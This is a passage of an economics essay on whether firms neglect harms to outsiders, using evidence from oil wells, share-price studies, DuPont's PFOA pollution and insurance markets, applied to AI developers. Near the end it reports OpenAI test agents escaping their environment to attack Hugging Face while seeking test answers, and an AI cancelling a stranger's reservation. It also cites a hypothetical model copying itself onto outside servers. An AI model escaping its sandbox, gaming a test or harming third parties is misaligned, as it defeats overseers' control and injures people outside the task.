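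Texas still had over 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37 per cent more than a year before, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. A campaigner quoted in the article blames sales of older wells to ever smaller companies. Boomhower's results show that the rule reduced the number of wells abandoned in the years around its introduction. The later rise is compatible with that, but it suggests that firms have adapted to the rule over the past two decades.

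### From leaking wells to dangers nobody has seen

In both studies, a legal rule changed how much firms could be made to pay, while the plants, wells and products stayed the same. Researchers can therefore attribute the change in safety to liability more confidently than they can attribute the difference between a hospital and a garage to competition. The victims were mostly third parties, people living near a landfill or drinking from an aquifer. Firms took less care when they bore less of the harm to outsiders, and careless firms left the industry when they had to bear more of it.

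Neither study tested the effect of competition, however. The Texas rule drove out many small drillers, but it also changed what drillers had to pay, so the results can't isolate the effect of having fewer rivals. The studies support the claim that firms neglect harms they don't pay for, but leave open whether competition makes the neglect worse. Oil drillers sell at a price they cannot influence, so a driller who paid for clean-up while others did not could not pass on the cost. A monopolist might have behaved better or just as badly. The Bestfoods data cover many industries, so an economist could check whether pollution rose more in those with more competitors.

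The harms were also familiar. Drillers know that abandoned wells leak, and an insurer can look up how often. When a harm has never happened, liability influences a firm only through the firm's own guess at the probability. Suppose a firm rich enough to pay the whole $1,000 million in the earlier example believes that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year when it is 1 in 100. It will expect to pay an average of $0.1 million a year, a tenth of what the judgment-proof firm expects to pay when it has the probability right. Ensuring that such a firm can pay would do little for safety unless somebody also corrected its estimate.

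The evidence on very large firms is also limited. The largest fifth of Texas drillers includes firms with revenues as low as about $1.05 million a year. The Bestfoods study includes much bigger companies, and subsidiaries of the publicly traded ones increased their pollution most, so size did not make companies careful once the law let them leave the risk in a subsidiary. Akey and Appel link this partly to managers' pay, since the increase came from firms whose managers gained more from swings in the share price. But few of these firms could expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. Trout calls that expectation charity hazard and lists it, along with a lack of assets, among the things that limit what a firm stands to lose.

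Neither study involved damage too large for anyone to cover. A company worth $1 trillion that might cause $10 trillion of harm, as people fear some AI developers could, has the same internalised share as the firm with $100 million and the $1,000 million plant. A government can require the smaller firm to obtain a guarantee for the missing $900 million because insurers have that much money, but no insurer could guarantee the missing $9 trillion.

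## Share-price studies: when reputation punishes a firm and when it does not

Even when no court makes a firm pay for harm, damage to its reputation might. If firms lost a lot of business after hurting strangers, unpriced harm would be a smaller problem than the leaking wells in Texas suggest. Economists estimate such losses from share prices. A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect, so a sudden drop after bad news reflects investors' estimate of everything the news will cost the company.

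### From a falling share price to a lost reputation

An event study compares how a company's shares moved when some news came out with how they would probably have moved without it. The economist takes about a year of daily prices from before the news and works out how closely the shares follow the market. For the day of the news,

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α is the shares' usual daily drift and β is how far they move, on average, when the market moves by 1 per cent. The part in brackets is the expected return.

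Suppose the solvent firm is listed on a stock exchange and worth $1,000 million. Over the past year its shares had no trend of their own and moved 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market. A regulator announces that the firm knowingly sold faulty bottles, fines it $2 million and orders it to pay customers $3 million. That day the market falls by 0.5 per cent and the firm's shares by 3.6 per cent. The market's fall accounts for 0.6 points of this, and the remaining 3 per cent, or $30 million, is the abnormal loss. The fine and the compensation explain $5 million of it. Economists attribute the other $25 million to lost reputation, meaning the profit investors expect the firm to lose because people will trade with it less, or on worse terms.

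The fall in a firm's share value that remains after subtracting known penalties may not all be reputational loss. Investors may expect further lawsuits, or the firm may have to give up a profitable practice. If the news leaked a month earlier, part of the loss is already in the price and the study misses it. Share prices also move for no visible reason, so a result from one company means little and economists average over many.

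### Cheated customers and injured strangers

In the United States, news of a case against a company often comes out in pieces over several years, which makes the fall in its share price hard to date. Up to 2011, Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange usually said nothing until they had finished an investigation, then announced the offence and the payment together. Private lawsuits rarely followed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, examined 341 of these announcements from 2001 to 2011. They kept 40 that involved listed companies and where, as far as they could tell, nothing had leaked and no other news had affected the price.

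In 26 cases the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage investments. In the other 14 it had wronged third parties, for example through lax checks on money laundering. The table gives average changes over the three days around the announcement, as a percentage of the company's value.

| | Customers or investors wronged | Third parties wronged |
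|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in value | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Remainder, read as reputation | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Firms that wronged their customers or investors lost about seven times as much in reputation as they had to pay. Firms that wronged outsiders lost nothing measurable, and the small gain in the last column could easily be chance. (Armour and colleagues describe the reputational loss as nearly nine times the fines. That holds for all 40 cases together if one leaves out compensation; with compensation the ratio is about five.)

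They offer a simple explanation. A customer who reads that her bank sold bad mortgage investments has reason to worry about her own, and she will want better terms or another bank. If she reads that the bank failed to check for money launderers, she learns nothing about her own account. The people the launderers hurt may be furious, but they have no business with the bank to take elsewhere. Some buyers in Bartling's laboratory markets paid extra to avoid harming strangers. If some bank customers do the same, they are too few for investors to notice.

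The third-party column is weaker than it looks because it covers only 14 cases. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the true effect could be a loss of more than 1 per cent. Half of those cases were failures to report transactions properly, for which HSBC and UBS, for instance, paid £100,000 each. Investors may have ignored them because the offences were dull, not because the victims were third parties. However, fines in third-party cases were on average larger relative to the company's value than fines in the other cases. The gap in share-price reaction between the two groups also narrows, from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points, when Armour and colleagues control for firm size, payment size, industry, and whether the case came after the financial crisis began.

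They also checked whether losses were larger in the customer cases only because the firms had to stop doing something profitable. Offences that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, brought no larger loss than those that had not, such as failing to protect customers' data.

Pollution is a better test of harm to outsiders, because it can make people ill. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties, and that companies with larger penalties lost more. Their sample was much larger than the British one, with 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*,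 repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In newer data they found smaller share-price losses and again no significant loss of reputation, although the average legal penalty had risen.

So a polluter's shares fall because of legal penalties rather than lost reputation. If a firm does $100 million of damage and pays $5 million, investors mark it down by about $5 million. An event study then records no reputational loss, and the firm has internalised 5 per cent of the damage. In an earlier working paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) found that the penalties varied so much that the researchers could explain very little of the variation, which must make penalties hard for a company to plan around.

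The pattern has held up fairly well. Armour and colleagues report that Karpoff and Lott found it in 1993, with large losses after frauds on a firm's trading partners and small losses after offences against the public. They also cite a 2017 study of a much larger set of corporate lawsuits, which found smaller reputational losses than earlier studies did, perhaps because it included milder cases.

The evidence is less settled for product accidents, which matter more to the claim under test than mis-sold mortgages do. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported in 1985 that when drug and car makers recalled defective products, their shareholders lost far more than the recalls cost directly. Three years later George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little sign that they had affected share prices. Buyers may learn little from a car recall, since every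 large manufacturer has them. The clearest evidence that reputation protects customers comes from financial misconduct, which is not enough to show that it protects their physical safety equally well.

### Setting the fine to match

A fine, like a risk levy, needs to cover only the harm whose cost the firm doesn't already bear. Wehrly points out in *CEJS Fellowship Summary* that it should therefore be larger where reputation does little to punish the firm. It also has to be larger when some offenders aren't caught. If the regulator catches only one in four, the fine for $100 of harm to strangers has to be $400.

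Armour and his co-authors argued on VoxEU that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties. In Britain, however, firms that had wronged third parties paid less, on average 0.19 per cent of their value against 0.31 per cent for other penalised firms, because they owed no compensation. The co-authors noted that banks had since paid far larger sums for misconduct over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and in the foreign exchange markets.

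### The incinerator DuPont did not build

An event study measures only how investors react once they know about a harm. It reveals little about what a firm expected when it chose to cause the harm, or about harms that stay hidden. A case study is the best evidence on those questions. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct a decision by the chemical company DuPont.

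From 1951 to 2013 DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and released it into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. By 1984 its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. That year they also found it in the tap water of nearby communities. The heads of the business units met in May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, install an incinerator to reduce the emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they decided to carry on, and DuPont then more than doubled production.

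Shapira and Zingales estimated what each choice was worth in 1984 money, counting future sums at a discount.

| | Value in 1984, $ million |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | about 1,100 |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | 18.8 |
| Harm to 70,000 neighbours | 369 |
| Fines and settlements DuPont later paid | about 100 |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low, covering only six diseases in the six nearest water districts and leaving out environmental damage. Even so, the harm was about 20 times the cost of the incinerator, so DuPont cut a corner by not installing it.

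DuPont eventually agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion, most of it in the mid-2000s and in 2017. At the interest rate Shapira and Zingales use, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than 5 cents in 1984, and the whole bill was worth about $100 million in 1984. Spending $18.8 million on the incinerator to avoid that bill made sense for shareholders only if the chance of being caught was above 19 per cent. DuPont would have borne 27 per cent of the harm if exposure had been certain. With a 19 per cent chance of exposure, its expected share was about 5 per cent, the point at which the incinerator breaks even.

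Nobody knows what odds of exposure the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that the odds must have been below 19 per cent, because DuPont was exposed only after several unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the neighbours' side, for example, and West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Four independent events with even odds would all happen only about 6 per cent of the time. But DuPont could have been found out in some other way, so the odds of this one route understate the overall odds of exposure. There is better evidence that the odds were low from 1991, when the EPA offered chemical companies an amnesty for unreported risks. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding a great deal without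 much fear of discovery.

The calculation overstates the incinerator's value to DuPont by assuming it would have saved the company the entire bill. DuPont had been releasing PFOA since 1951 and would still have owed something for the years before 1984, so the true break-even probability was probably higher than 19 per cent.

Reputation played little part. By the time the news broke, the managers of the 1980s had died or retired, or the press did not mention them. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. Some harms people expect from AI, such as a slow loss of trust in what they read, closely fit the second description.

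DuPont's treatment of its workers and its neighbours shows how one company can treat partners and strangers differently. After a study by its supplier linked PFOA to birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored seven pregnant employees, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. It moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit but told neither the authorities nor the neighbours. At the 1984 meeting, executives heard that employees' exposure was within the company's limits. The memo of the meeting contains no such assurance about the people drinking the water. Workers were closer to the chemical, so there was a medical reason to protect them first, but that doesn't explain why DuPont didn't tell the neighbours.

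### AI companies

Economists cannot run an event study on OpenAI because its shares do not trade on an exchange. Other developers belong to listed companies so large that the effect of an AI accident on the share price is hard to detect. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares commonly move by 1.5 per cent a day, a loss of $10 billion is only a third of 1 per cent of its value, too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

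The choice of benchmark can also hide part of a company's loss. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that experts in securities lawsuits usually compare a company's shares with its industry as well as with the whole market. The industry comparison works when bad news about one company does not affect the others. Suppose an accident at one AI developer takes 6 per cent off its shares and 4 per cent off its rivals', because investors now expect customers to distrust them all. Measured against its industry, the developer seems to have lost only 2 per cent, although the accident cost it 6.

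For OpenAI, the nearest substitute for a share price is revenue. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, The Business Times reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of more than $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). At the end of September, Axios put the figure near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. The share-price studies would lead us to expect this, since the victim was an outsider and OpenAI's customers had no particular reason to fear for themselves.

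I would not put much weight on it, however.

Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two outlets may have counted different things. OpenAI also began selling a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, when demand for AI was already growing quickly. Revenue might have grown even faster without the breach, but there is no identical company that avoided one to compare it with.

Opinion polls show widespread distrust of AI and its developers, but no single company loses much business because of it. A lawyers' note in the National Law Review cites a Pew survey in which 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 67 per cent expected AI to have consequences that people can't control. People who distrust every developer have no reason to switch from one to another. They may sit on juries, though, and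 the note warns that companies will enter court with a credibility deficit and that shareholders could sue directors who failed to demand proper controls. Both would be costs imposed through the law, like the polluters' fines.

Staff could matter more to AI companies than to DuPont. Researchers trade with their employer, as customers do, and can see a danger to outsiders more easily than customers can. An AI developer that lost its best people to a rival would suffer for its carelessness even if it never lost a sale. At DuPont, doctors and lawyers objected and the business heads overruled them, but a scarce AI researcher may have more bargaining power than a company toxicologist in West Virginia. A private company has no share price to reflect such departures, and at a listed company they might happen too slowly to show up in a study that covers three days.

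The method also handles the cost of new regulation badly. If investors expect an accident to bring stricter rules, the price drop includes the expected cost, which the economist mistakes for lost reputation. If they don't expect stricter rules, the price drop doesn't include that cost. Any new rules would bind careful developers as well as the one that caused the accident.

The method can entirely miss damage to the whole industry's reputation, as in Trout's Three Mile Island example. If an accident at one of five equal developers costs each of them $20 billion in lost business, a study that compares that developer with the other four will find no loss.

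## Insurance markets: what premiums, exclusions and mandates reveal

A share price can react only to a harm that investors know about, but an insurer has to price the harm in advance and loses money if the price is too low. If firms had to buy cover against claims from the people they might injure, the premium would make them bear a cost that lawsuits and lost reputation often fail to impose. But insurance can also make a firm careless, because the insurer pays when things go wrong.

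### How a policy makes a firm more careful, or less

Economists call this carelessness moral hazard. Its severity depends mostly on what the insurer knows. In Shavell's example, an accident causes a loss of 100, and moderate care, which costs 3, cuts the chance of an accident from 15 to 10 per cent. The table gives the expected cost to a firm under strict liability, with and without a policy that pays the whole loss.

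| | No care | Moderate care | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, assets of 100 | 15 | 13 | Takes care |
| No insurance, assets of 40 | 6 | 7 | Takes no care |
| Full cover, same premium for every firm | 15 | 18 | Takes no care |
| Full cover, premium set by the firm's care | 15 | 13 | Takes care |

If insurers charge every firm the same premium, a firm that pays for precautions gets no discount, so no firm takes them. The richer firm, which was careful without insurance, becomes careless, and the poorer firm stays careless. A premium that depends on care makes both firms careful, but the poorer firm will buy such a policy only if the law requires it, because it is judgment-proof.

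An insurer that can't observe how careful a firm is can make the firm bear part of each loss, called a deductible. Here, care would save the firm money only if the deductible exceeded 60, which a firm with assets of 40 could not pay. Insurers can also inspect the premises, require certain precautions, and refuse a claim from a firm that broke the terms.

Insurers sometimes pay for research too. The four solvent firms in the earlier example would each have gained $500,000 from a $1 million safety study, so none would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all four would save $2 million in claims and might well pay for it. Trout makes the same point about house fires in an article for the Institute for Law & AI. A fireproof house also protects the houses next door. Its owner has little reason to care about that, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does.

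American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and its mark later became a condition of cover and then part of the law. They also set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit the institute with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The institute probably contributed, but so did better roads, better medicine and government rules, and the insurers' share is unknown.

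### Where insurers have the most room to help

Trout turns these examples into a two-step test. He first asks whether something was already distorting firms' care before they bought insurance, because an insurer cannot improve on firms that were careful to begin with. He then asks whether the insurer can reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. From this he concludes that insurers could do the most good in large, rare accidents that hurt third parties. His example for AI is a model that copies itself onto outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

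This agrees closely with the claim under test, since insurers have the most room where firms bear the least of the harm. But Trout did not try to measure the effects. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sets safety standards for AI products and, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), works with large insurers to offer policies to companies that meet them. He completed the research before he joined. His conclusion also does not entirely suit insurers, because he thinks the good effect is unlikely unless the government requires developers to buy catastrophe cover and steers them towards a single specialised insurer.

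Trout accepts that insurance can cover a firm's accidents but not its deliberate wrongdoing, and that insurers cannot do the work of the police.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that premiums change behaviour comes from petrol stations. Fuel that leaks from an underground tank can contaminate groundwater and other people's wells. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered tank owners to prove they could pay for a clean-up and damage to third parties. They could buy private insurance of at least $1 million per accident or join a state fund that offered similar protection.

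Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all created funds. A typical fund charged $100 a tank each year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and got most of its money from a petrol tax. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

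*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared what happened next in the three states. Private premiums varied a great deal with the equipment. Zurich, a large insurer, charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for an old single-walled one. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner premiums with a present value of more than $5,300, and it cost only about $3,000 more to buy. The table gives the number of leaks reported each year per 100 sites, including closed sites.

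| | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. They fell by 3.95 per 100 sites in Michigan and by 2.42 in Illinois, and Yin and colleagues attribute the difference of 1.53 to Michigan's switch to private insurance. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 sites, that difference amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and around $400 million saved in clean-up costs.

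That figure rests on the assumption that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by as many points as Illinois's. Michigan already had older tanks and more leaks, so its rate may have had further to fall. If, without the switch, its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50, and the switch would account for about 2,000 fewer leaks, which is still a large effect. But only one state changed its system, so something else in Michigan could explain part of the gap.

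Site closures do not seem to explain the difference in reported leaks between Michigan and Illinois. Between 1990 and 2003 the share of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. Michigan's owners closed or upgraded their bad tanks gradually, whereas many in Illinois waited for the federal deadline. Private insurance also gave owners a new reason to hide leaks, since reporting one raised Zurich's premium by 10 to 20 per cent. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did so, because the fine for hiding a suspected leak was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the ground before buying a site.

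The study compares two kinds of insurance, as in the last two rows of the earlier table, rather than insurance with no insurance. Many stations were too small to pay for a serious leak, so liability without insurance might have done little. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work where fines do not, because a small firm can escape a fine by going bankrupt.

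Compulsory cover can also stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The solvent maker that skipped a $10 safety step could sell at $50 while its safer rival had to charge $60. If both had to buy cover that reflected the harm they were likely to do, the careless firm would pay $20 a unit in premiums and have to charge $70.

Insurers had an easy job with fuel tanks, however, because they could learn a tank's age and material from a form and use thousands of earlier leaks to estimate how much each mattered. They have no such record for a kind of accident that has never happened.

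### Reactors: a capped bill that the whole industry shares

Nuclear power is the nearest precedent for insuring a rare disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators must buy as much private insurance as they can get, which led insurers to form a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. If a major accident costs more than this insurance covers, every operator must then pay a further premium, as Reddy explains in an essay on AI liability. The Act also caps total liability.

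Suppose, with invented figures, that the pool pays the first $1 billion and that each of 50 operators then owes up to $200 million. The industry would pay at most $11 billion. If an accident caused $100 billion in damage, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $89 billion, and the cap would amount to a subsidy for nuclear power. Economists disagree about the size of this subsidy because it depends on the chance of the accident. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy is worth $890,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.9 million. An error in the assumed damage changes the subsidy nearly as much.

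Capped liability can make operators bear more of the harm than unlimited liability would, if they must carry insurance up to a cap that is higher than their own worth. Without insurance, an operator worth $3 billion could not pay more than that even if its liability were unlimited. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses this argument to recommend that AI developers bear strict but limited liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance and a cap set well above what they could pay themselves. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful.

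In the invented example, an operator whose reactor melts down pays the same $200 million after the event as each of the 49 others, so this layer hardly punishes it for its own carelessness but gives its peers good reason to watch it. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, requires its members to join the institute. Trout describes a case in which a company ignored the institute's warnings. The institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

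It is hard to know how much of this to credit to insurance. Reactor owners lose money whenever a plant shuts down, as Hausman's study of reactor sales suggested, and regulators can order a shutdown. Trout himself lists the constant threat of government action among the conditions that made self-regulation work.

### Who will insure AI

Most insurance for AI today resembles Michigan's state fund. More than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) was "silent" as of March 2026, meaning that the policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The report's co-authors include people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under a silent policy, the premium doesn't depend on how the company uses AI.

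Insurers have started to close this gap by withdrawing cover. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary liability policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to any product that incorporated AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, whose standard forms most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One, CG 40 47, removes cover for both bodily injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. The other, CG 40 48, removes cover only for advertising injury.

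Neither form distinguishes customers from strangers. Both follow the kinds of claims for which courts award damages, as one would expect of insurers concerned with what they will have to pay, but this does not directly support the view that third parties fare worse.

An exclusion can encourage safety, because a company without cover has to pay for its own mistakes, if it can, and so has more reason to avoid them. Trout and colleagues worry about the effect on adoption, and cite a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. Some of that delay is sensible if the errors are costly enough.

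Insurers are also introducing policies that cover AI risks. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB sells AI liability cover to small businesses, and QBE will cover fines under the European Union's AI Act for companies that can demonstrate compliance with its governance rules. Fines are meant to deter violations, and whether QBE's cover weakens that deterrent depends on how strictly it checks compliance.

AI developers can buy little cover relative to their potential liabilities. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion claim. Developers also hold the usual corporate policies, such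 as general liability and cyber insurance, but brokers and insurers think claims could exceed the limits on these policies. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

Insurers are short of capacity partly because AI claims could arrive together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and $200 million will be enough in well over 99 years out of 100. If they all use the same model and claims arise only when it fails for everyone at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year out of 100. Trout and colleagues use a count in which three providers supply over 80 per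 cent of business deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but he was concerned about a failure in a widely used model that set off thousands of claims.

Some people in the industry therefore want the federal government to cover the largest losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for rare, extreme ones. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could just about cover a catastrophe in the low tens of billions, and that governments would have to cover most of anything larger. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

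A free government guarantee would make the problem worse by removing whatever fear of ruin developers still had. If the government charged for the guarantee, the premium would be a form of risk levy. Much of the lobbying aims instead at faster adoption. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, presents a healthy AI insurance market as a way to speed up adoption, but a subsidised market could do that without making anything safer.

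Competition has already led AI developers to offer one kind of cover without a mandate. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over its AI tools, and OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. These promises won business because they protected customers, but a developer gains very few sales by promising to compensate people who aren't its customers.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

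Insurers have sold cover against hacking and data loss for decades, but the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that it has rarely made policyholders more secure. Trout summarises several complaints from critics of regulation by insurance. They say that insurers underprice cover to win customers, much as careless manufacturers underprice their products, and that insurers settle for box-ticking. They also say that some insurers have helped policyholders hide information that could be used against them in court. When a company hides how hackers got in, others can't learn from the attack.

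Trout and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a decade of costly ambiguity over what cyber policies covered, and they want insurers to replace the annual questionnaire with repeated technical tests. They also concede that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse, because the criminal isn't the policyholder and pays no premium.

Trout replies that cyber insurance is the wrong comparison for catastrophic AI risk. Cyber insurers compete for customers, so one that demands expensive precautions loses customers to less demanding rivals. A catastrophe at an AI developer would cost so much that insurers would have to pool their money to cover it, which would end the competition between them. A mandate would stop developers from going uninsured. A single insurer with a handful of clients could afford to employ engineers and inspect each client closely.

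This is a fair answer to the complaint about competition but a weaker one to the complaint about knowledge. Hacking and AI change faster than insurers can collect records, and one of the disasters people fear most from AI is deliberate misuse by criminals. Trout and colleagues themselves say that AI agents are becoming harder to insure because their abilities are improving faster than their reliability.

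Even a poorly informed insurer might improve inspections, though. An auditor whom a developer hires has the same motive to be lenient as New York's garages. One whom an insurer hires does not, since the insurer pays if the auditor misses something. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, expects insurers to demand independent audits before they cover AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. (AIUC helps to fund the institute he founded to promote such audits.)

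Insurers' power to refuse a claim can also backfire. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that if a company's staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some cases deny its executives cover for personal liability. That would give executives a strong reason to act on such reports, but also a reason to discourage people from writing them.

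### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, September 2026) proposed that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout also has ties to it. Trout had earlier argued that any mandate should rule out pure captives, insurers wholly owned by the company they insure, because a company that pays premiums to itself has transferred no risk.

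Suppose five developers form a mutual insurer that shares losses equally up to $20 billion. A $20 billion accident at one of them would cost each $4 billion. Each would therefore have a large stake in its rivals' safety, which it lacks today unless an accident damages the whole industry. But a careless developer that could have afforded the full $20 billion would pay less than it would have alone. To offset this, the mutual would have to charge riskier members higher premiums or expel them. It would not cover harm above $20 billion.

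The nuclear comparison is weaker than it seems because AI developers compete for the same customers. American utilities in 1979 mostly had their own territories, so a utility could let a neighbour's engineers into its plant without losing customers to them. A thorough inspection of an unreleased AI model would show a rival what the developer was about to release. An independent staff bound to secrecy could reduce this problem, as long as the members trusted it.

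A mutual could also be used to restrain competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already working on a joint standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times), and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel in the name of safety. The accusation has some force, since standards that only the largest firms can afford would keep out newcomers. In the race models, though, an agreement among rivals to slow down made everyone safer. Whether the public gained would depend on the standards. The members would write them with their own losses in mind, and those losses stop at the mutual's limit.

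### What a refusal to insure reveals

Insurers can charge more for a high risk, so high risk alone is not a reason to refuse coverage. They refuse when they can't estimate the risk, can't tell careful customers from careless ones, fear that all the claims will come at once, or don't have enough money to pay them. Several of these reasons apply to AI. None of them shows that the expected harm is large, so the insurers' retreat is not proof that AI is too dangerous, though people sometimes take it that way.

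Whether a station is refused cover also depends on the insurer. According to Yin, Kunreuther and White, three insurers were asked in 1997 about the same type of station, with three bare steel tanks from 1975 and no protection against corrosion. One declined, one quoted $3,800 a year and the third quoted $5,610. Availability also changes over time. Private cover for tanks was scarce and expensive in the 1980s, but by 1995 Michigan could require every owner to buy it.

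Insurers' willingness to cover a risk is no better as a sign of safety. They covered terrorism until the September 2001 attacks, then withdrew so abruptly that, according to Trout and colleagues, major construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

Even a carefully calculated premium barely reflects the worst outcomes, because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. For example, if an AI developer has a $50 million policy and a 5 per cent chance each year of an ordinary claim that uses up the whole limit, a fair premium is $2.5 million a year. Adding a 0.1 per cent annual chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm raises the expected harm to the world by $10 billion a year, but raises the fair premium by only $50,000.

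## The record of AI harms so far: who was hurt and who paid

Insurers could price the risk of a fuel tank leaking because thousands of tanks had already leaked. AI has no such history, but by late 2026 enough had gone wrong that courts and regulators were arguing over who should pay. The cases so far show what can happen, but not how often.

Some of the harms are tiny. The National Law Review mentions an AI system that cancelled a stranger's reservation so that its own user could jump a waiting list. The developer kept a satisfied customer, and nobody is likely to sue over the stranger's lost place.

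### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and it found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service.

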